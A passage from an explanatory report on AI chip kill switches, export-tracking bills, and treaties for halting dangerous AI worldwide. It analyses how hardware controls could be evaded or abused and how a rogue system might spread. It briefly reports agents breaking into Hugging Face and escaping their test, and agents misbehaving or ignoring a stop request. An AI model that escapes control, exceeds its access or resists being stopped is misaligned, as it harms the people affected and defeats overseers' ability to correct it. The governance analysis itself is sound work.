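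Dividing a key among several people changes how many of them must agree, but not how many chips they can stop. Petrie also proposes different keys for different batches of chips, so that a thief who steals one key can unlock only one batch. Separate keys would also limit how many chips one group of keyholders could stop. If chips in Europe and Japan had different keys, the European keyholders could not shut down the chips in a Tokyo hospital by refusing to sign.

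Even with a single key, an authoriser could stop one owner's chips by refusing only that owner's requests. With separate keys, no one group of keyholders can stop all the chips. Suppose that each of five regions has its own group, with three of five signatures required. On the numbers above, there is about a 0.6% chance that at least one region stops wrongly, but the other four would probably keep running. However, if a danger calls for a stop everywhere, the chance that at least one region fails to stop is about 4%, compared with 0.9% for a single group.

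Giving each owner a separate key would narrow each keyholder's control further. The clinic company could hold the only key to its own chips, so no foreign government could switch them off by withholding a signature. This would suit organisations that want to stop their own mistakes, but an owner running agents to commit fraud would also hold the only key and would keep signing renewals. Stopping a hostile owner requires someone else to hold a key, and a regional group could do so without gaining power over the rest of the world.

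Petrie's main design also has practical difficulties. It builds the public key into the circuit, so the manufacturer would have to choose the region before making the chip. A chip resold from Germany to Japan would still need German signatures. A purely random nonce also doesn't identify the chip it came from, so an approved owner could submit requests for a smuggled chip along with its own. Petrie describes another version in which each nonce includes the block's identity. This would make such requests easier to detect, but would give the authoriser more information about who owns which chips.

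### Nvidia's rejection and China's questions

In August 2025 Nvidia publicly rejected kill switches in its chips, arguing that they would damage trust in American technology and give hackers a permanent weakness to exploit. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* also warned that an earlier proposal, for chips with licences that a regulator would renew, would give hackers a tempting target and that governments could use it to shut down projects they disliked.

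Petrie's design answers part of the security objection. The chip holds no secret that could unlock other chips, and using several kinds of security block could protect against a flaw in any one kind. But the authoriser remains a target, and dividing its key makes theft harder but doesn't make outages less likely. Aarne and Petrie propose that independent inspectors test about one chip in every thousand in detail. If an attacker had altered 1,000 chips, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. This testing would help against large-scale sabotage, but it would probably miss an attack on a few chips.

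Foreign buyers worry instead that even a switch that works perfectly could be controlled by the wrong party. Days before Nvidia's statement, China's internet regulator had questioned the company about the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market under US export limits. According to the newsletter article *Kill Switch Or Chaos?*, the regulator asked for explanations and proof concerning alleged security risks, and pointed to calls by US lawmakers for ways to verify where chips are. The inquiry shows that a proposal in Washington can make buyers suspicious of chips already on sale, though it doesn't show that the H20 had a hidden switch.

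The June 2026 suspension gave European companies a reason to run open models on their own servers. If those servers needed licences from the United States, the companies would again depend on an American decision. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disablement, and a political rather than a technical one. Many governments would not accept a switch that gave another country so much power over them.

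Proponents reply that no single country has to control the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest publishing it for international review, or developing a new one jointly. Rival blocs could each build a security processor, and the chip would work only if the two agreed. This guards against a secret way of bypassing the rules, but it also lets a fault or a deliberate refusal in either processor stop the chip. Aarne and Petrie also advise against letting one bloc build the only licensing processor for another's chips, because the builder could use hidden flaws to restrict those chips.

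Licences could instead be valid with a signature from any one of several governments. The United States could not then disable European chips on its own if another government was willing to sign. But a government could also protect its own companies from a stop that everyone else considered necessary. This arrangement may suit countries that fear a wrongful stop more than a missed one, and buyers would probably accept it more readily than an American veto.

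A built-in public key also ties companies to one authoriser. They use chips for years and can't switch if that authoriser becomes hostile or corrupt. FlexHEG is more adaptable because an approved update could change who signs and how many signatures are needed, but the existing signatories would have to approve any update that reduced their own power.

Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system could be abused. They argue that governments are unlikely to adopt one unless they come to see AI as about as dangerous as nuclear technology, and that they would then impose some form of control anyway. A jointly held system might be fairer than the controls governments would impose separately. But the June order is a reason for caution, because the US government restricted two models without publishing evidence of danger anywhere near that scale. Once a switch existed, officials might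 use it against much smaller dangers than its designers had in mind.

### Chip-security bills in Congress

Congress is close to requiring that exported AI chips be easier to trace, but not that they have an off-switch. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

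The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that supporters cited the case of three people charged with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips to China. By November the Senate had added the Act to its version of the annual defence bill, although the administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Senate version also included the AI Overwatch Act, on chip sales to China, and the Match Act, on chipmaking equipment.

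On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved including all three in the final defence bill. Eastland reports that he was the last lawmaker whose consent was needed. Congress, which has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, still had to pass this one. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), published the same day as Scott's approval, Brendan Steinhauser of the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI gave at least a couple of the chip measures up to a 65% chance of passing. In 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with White House support, that removed a different chip bill from the defence package.

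An industry group that includes Nvidia had objected that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. Proponents reply that a chip can show roughly where it is by answering a signed message from a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer returns within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

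Nvidia earlier resisted tracking but has since moved towards the proponents' position. On 30 November it announced that it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report the location of chips for US government audits. However, knowing a chip's location doesn't let an auditor stop it.

A location check could become an off-switch with little change, however. A manufacturer could make chips lock when they can't prove that they are in an approved country, and whoever ran the location servers could then disable chips by not answering them. Petrie and colleagues suggest hiding each chip's identity from the servers, so that operators couldn't single out one owner, and letting chips rely on servers in several countries, so that no operator alone could cut off a whole region. The Chip Security Act also directs the Commerce Department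 to study further safeguards against the misuse, theft and diversion of chips. That study could lead Congress to consider an off-switch.

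## Proposals for a worldwide halt, and who would hold it

Off-switches in chips could become part of a system for halting dangerous AI everywhere. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have worked out what such a system would require and drafted a treaty to create it. They fear that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task, would lead to human extinction. A worldwide halt might prevent a disaster that local operators missed, but the people in charge of it would have power over every country that uses AI.

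### Why some researchers want to reach every copy

The case for a worldwide halt starts from the possibility that a single uncontrolled AI system could do irreversible harm, such as by helping someone release a new virus. Local switches would then protect people only if every one of them worked, which becomes less likely as their number grows. If each switch works 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all of them work is about 82% with 20 switches but only about 0.004% with 1,000.

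The evidence for harm on that scale is mostly expert opinion. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. These are guesses about systems nobody has built. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did escape their test, but the company shut them out and rebuilt its machines. But governments can't wait for proof of an irreversible harm, because it would come only after the harm had happened.

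There is better evidence that local operators may be slow or unwilling to stop. OpenAI's staff saw their agents misbehaving in June and let them continue, and someone using a model for fraud doesn't want to stop it. Competition also discourages companies from stopping. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's safety framework allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. In Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, Leo Gao of OpenAI says that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". OpenAI did hold back its largest training run for several weeks in August, so Gao's claim is a little too strong, but a company loses much less from a pause of weeks than from one of years.

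Finally, a stopped copy can start again on another server, which is a good reason to want a stop that covers more machines but also makes one harder to build. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, consider what authorities could do about a rogue system that had spread to personal computers. The authorities could try to trace it through its internet addresses. Cloud companies, banks and online job sites could check that their customers were human, so that the system couldn't earn money or rent more machines.

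If that failed, the remaining options would be to cut off parts of the electricity grid, disable electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse, or use cyberweapons. Barnett and colleagues are unsure whether even these would work, and a blackout would harm many people who had nothing to do with the system. A worldwide halt is therefore most useful while the dangerous model is still in data centres, or before anyone has trained it.

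### What authorities would need

Barnett and colleagues distinguish three activities that authorities might have to restrict: training a new model, retraining an existing one, and running a finished one (inference). If nobody has yet built a dangerous model, limits on training may be enough. Once one exists, authorities also need to control inference, which is far more intrusive because it affects everyone who uses AI.

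Every plan that Barnett and colleagues examine depends on controlling AI chips. They see no technological obstacle to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres or imposing controls inside them. Governments could also close chip factories and let rivals confirm this by satellite. But they give their lowest rating to chips that report their own location or enforce rules, and to monitoring through software, and most of the plans rely on at least one measure with that rating. The ratings cover only technology, so a high rating for inspections doesn't mean that China or the United States would admit the other's inspectors to its data centres.

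The ratings also suggest that a crude halt would be possible sooner than a precise one. Inspectors can confirm that a data centre is switched off much more easily than they can confirm that it is running only approved models. Under one plan, governments that act only after AI has done substantial harm would switch chips off completely or, if the tools exist by then, allow work that inspectors could verify. Without those tools, a hospital's triage system would have to stop along with everything else, much as Anthropic had to disconnect Americans in June because it couldn't identify foreigners.

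Another way to avoid this problem is to stop making chips instead of stopping the ones in use. Barnett and colleagues describe a moratorium on producing new AI chips, which rival governments could easily verify. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a variation they call a "hardwired pause", in which factories would stop making chips that can train advanced models and make inference-only chips instead. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, write in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus, that the pause might last ten years.

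The supply chain makes a worldwide halt more practical than it sounds. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it depends on a single German firm for mirrors. Members of the group argue in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that going well beyond today's best models would take hundreds of thousands of chips running for months or years. A cheat would have to disguise all of that work as ordinary inference throughout.

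A hardwired pause would leave the clinic company's purchasing agent running, so a mistaken pause would do much less immediate harm than a mistaken shutdown. But a pause would not stop a dangerous model already in use. It could also create a new kind of gatekeeper. Holliday notes that manufacturers could make chips that run only approved models, and whoever approved the models would decide which AI the world could use.

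### MIRI's draft treaty

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, based partly on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher and colleagues later made a much more detailed proposal, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban superintelligence and limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

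| Operations used | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² to train a model | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ to train a model | US and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing |
| More than 10²⁴ to train a model | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medical technology |
| More than 10²³ to retrain an existing model | Banned |

The ban would have covered DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025 and used three times the maximum permitted training compute. A cluster of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach the lower compute limit in about a week and the upper one in about two years. Countries would have to move any larger cluster into a declared, monitored facility within 120 days.

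The treaty would also restrict research, because better methods let developers do more with the same chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run at the lower limit would produce a model as capable as one trained at the upper limit today. The limits would therefore have to keep falling, and might eventually apply to ordinary computers.

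A technical body would run the system day to day. If monitoring revealed worrying behaviour, the body could pause one training run, or a whole class of them, until it considered them safe. Its director-general could also tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the tighter limits would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep them. This expiry is a useful protection that the AI Kill Switch Act lacks. It doesn't apply to pause orders, though either government could veto them.

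None of this would switch off every copy of a model. The treaty would let people keep using existing models, including open-weight ones, because Scher and colleagues accept that nobody could prevent it. They acknowledge that a model dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe through ordinary use would require more invasive controls. The treaty is therefore better suited to the risk of a future superintelligence than to an attack by existing agents.

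### The danger from whoever holds the switch

Suppose a Brazilian university wants to train a medium-sized model on medical records in Portuguese. Under the draft treaty, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve it. Brazil could complain to the coalition's executive council, but the council's only initial members would be the United States and China.

Those two governments would also be hard to hold to the rules. The council needs consensus to find that a country has broken the treaty or to order a challenge inspection, which is a search of a suspected secret site. So either government could block an inspection of its own data centres, although the other could still monitor it through satellites, spies and whistleblowers. Brazil would have no such veto. The council could amend the treaty without the consent of the other members, and a country would have to give up its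 large clusters before leaving.

The holder of a worldwide switch could use it to coerce other countries. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the US share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at about 5%. Much of the world therefore already depends on decisions made in Washington, as European customers discovered in June. A power to halt only new training would add less to that dependence than a power to halt running models, because a country can postpone a research project more easily than it can replace the software in its hospitals.

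Whoever held the power to halt AI worldwide might also seize power by halting everyone else's AI and exempting their own. MIRI's treaty would make this difficult for one superpower acting alone, since the other could veto an exception, but the two could still agree to exempt each other.

Scher and colleagues reply that the world is already heading towards a worse concentration of power. They argue that without a halt, one to ten people might control the first superintelligence, with little public oversight. Barnett and colleagues also include authoritarian rule among the dangers a halt would reduce. They cite work by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar on how a small group could use AI to carry out a coup.

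This reply has some force, but it depends on somebody being able to control a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues' main argument for a halt is that developers are not on track to learn how to do that. Either outcome would be a reason to halt, but someone who finds the main argument convincing should give less weight to the danger of an all-powerful company. The reply also compares the treaty only with having no treaty, so it doesn't show that two governments should hold the power rather than a larger group of countries.

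Scher and colleagues suggest limiting abuse through shared international control, narrow legal powers and transparency, without working these out in detail. Barnett and colleagues concede that a halt would mean a "significant expansion of international governmental authority", but argue that waiting until dangerous systems are in use would require even more intrusive measures. That is plausible for personal computers, which governments could leave alone for now but might have to monitor later.

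A mistaken halt is worse when it is worldwide, because no unaffected places are left to help. A mistaken ban on training would delay new medicines and other benefits, but mistakenly shutting down models already in use could interrupt medical treatment the same day. This is a strong reason to keep the two powers separate and to require much more evidence before anyone shuts down models in use.

A central system would also attract attackers. The technical body would keep a register of every large cluster, with its location and serial numbers, and could examine developers' code and training data. The draft has some protections, such as forbidding inspectors to remove storage devices, but a spy who infiltrated the body would still learn a great deal. Scher and colleagues want chips in fewer places partly because this makes them easier to disable, but it would also make them easier for a hostile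 state to disable.

### Buterin's all-or-nothing signatures

In January 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) that large-scale AI hardware should need regular signatures from three international bodies to keep running. The bodies could not sign for some devices and not others, so any halt would apply to all such hardware worldwide. Coinlive describes the idea as a global "soft pause".

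Each of Petrie's chips requests its own licence, so an authoriser can refuse one owner and approve another. In Buterin's scheme, a signature could authorise all AI hardware to run for the week. Once the three bodies had published it, any owner could copy it and use it anywhere. The bodies could not disconnect a critic, a competitor or a foreign country without disconnecting everyone, including their own supporters.

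Buterin's scheme would have made the June order impossible in its original form, because no signature could have excluded foreigners. It also gives the holders a reason for restraint, because any halt would hurt the country that wanted it. One analyst expected the June suspension to collapse partly because it hurt Americans as well.

A halt that treated every country equally would still harm the United States, which has 75% of computing capacity, far more than a country with almost no data centres. As with any chip licence that needs every signature, one body could stop everything by refusing to sign or by accident, and a body whose backers had little to lose from a halt could threaten one to win concessions.

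The scheme is also useless against smaller dangers. If one data centre were running agents that attacked hospitals, the bodies could stop it only by stopping the hospitals' own systems too. They would probably do nothing, and rightly, so someone closer to the data centre would still need the power to stop it.

Equal treatment depends on every lock working. A country that had secretly disabled its own locks could refuse to sign and keep its AI running. Aarne and Petrie also saw this danger in jointly held licences. Older chips without locks would create a milder form of this problem. Like any group of keyholders, the three bodies would also need to be independent of one another.

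Srugim's *הקריאה למאסק וצוקרברג*, a Hebrew news article, reports that Buterin has since proposed a temporary slowdown with triggers set in advance, such as a global pandemic, a sharp rise in unemployment caused by automation, or signs that people were losing control of AI. Until one of these happened, development would continue as normal. Fixed triggers would leave officials less room for abuse, but these vary in how clear they are. Governments measure unemployment regularly, though they might argue for months about how much of it AI had caused. "Signs" of lost control is so vague that it could include an agent ignoring a request to stop.

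### Letting each state stop its own systems

Countries could instead agree to halt AI on their own territory and check that the others had done the same. Similarly, under the arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, each country carried out its own obligations and the other verified them with satellites and visits. The 1991 START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. MIRI's treaty also requires each country to enforce the limits within its borders, but it adds a central body and gives two members a veto.

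Without the central body, no government alone could shut down the AI models used by another country's hospitals, at least if those models ran in the hospitals' own country. A wrongful stop would affect one country's data centres and their customers, and other countries could offer those customers replacements. Fewer people would also have to agree before a country could act on its own evidence.

The drawback is that every country with enough chips would have to cooperate. By the Korea Times' figures, the United States and China could together halt about 90% of the world's capacity. That would end most large-scale use of a dangerous model, but if one surviving copy could cause a catastrophe, the remaining 10% would be more than enough to run it. Other countries could do little on their own about models hosted abroad.

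Fear of falling behind would make governments reluctant to pause first. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They think an agreement between the United States and China that nobody enforced in other countries might last a couple of years. Verification reduces the fear of falling behind by showing each side that the other has stopped, which is why they would accept such intrusive inspections.

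Inspections work better against secret projects that take months than in emergencies. Under MIRI's draft, a country must admit inspectors within 24 hours after the council orders a challenge inspection. The agents at Hugging Face spread across several clusters in less than 13 hours. If an attack moved that fast, other countries would have to rely on the host government to act first and let them check afterwards.

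If the host government refused to halt, other governments would have few peaceful ways to force it. After measures such as sanctions, MIRI's proposed treaty would allow any member to take "Protective Actions", including sabotage, seizing chips or bombing a data centre. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker would have to publish its reasons and stop once the danger had passed. The other members would promise not to retaliate against an action that followed these rules. The council would review the attack only afterwards, and the United States or China could veto a finding against itself.

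Barnett and colleagues summarise a plan by Dan Hendrycks and two colleagues that relies on this kind of threat from the start. States would deter one another from building destabilising AI by threatening to sabotage it. No central body would hold the power to stop AI, but each powerful country would claim a right to stop its rivals. A wrongful stop could start a war, so this is the most dangerous way to achieve worldwide reach without a worldwide authority.

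### Where governments and companies stand

By late 2026, many people at leading AI companies wanted the world to be able to slow AI development, but they had not agreed on how. More than 1,200 employees signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The statement urged the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI research, but did not call for a pause. Signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, another AI company, signed but would prefer companies to design the tools voluntarily before the government steps in. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed in the belief that a planned response is better than a panicked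 one.

On 22 November, Pachocki made a more specific proposal, asking developers to accept common limits on new models until they can better understand and monitor them. The proposal appears in The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Lower perplexity usually means a more capable model.

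OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the idea, but Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should apply. Perplexity would also fail to reflect some dangers, because training an agent to use tools can make it better at breaking into computers without making it better at predicting text. The proposal would therefore depend heavily on the "other measurements" that Pachocki mentions but does not specify.

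Governments have committed to less than a worldwide halt. On 29 September, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary safety commitments. President Trump opposes broad restrictions on AI development, which could bring him into conflict with the Democrats who won control of Congress in November. Nautilus reports that the American and Chinese governments have both so far refused to slow AI through regulation.

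In Britain, Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September to ban superintelligence and require the government to seek an international ban, according to Miotti in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. Miotti, whose group ControlAI campaigns for such laws, adds that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced similar legislation in the United States. Later that month, world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their words but asked for practical solutions.
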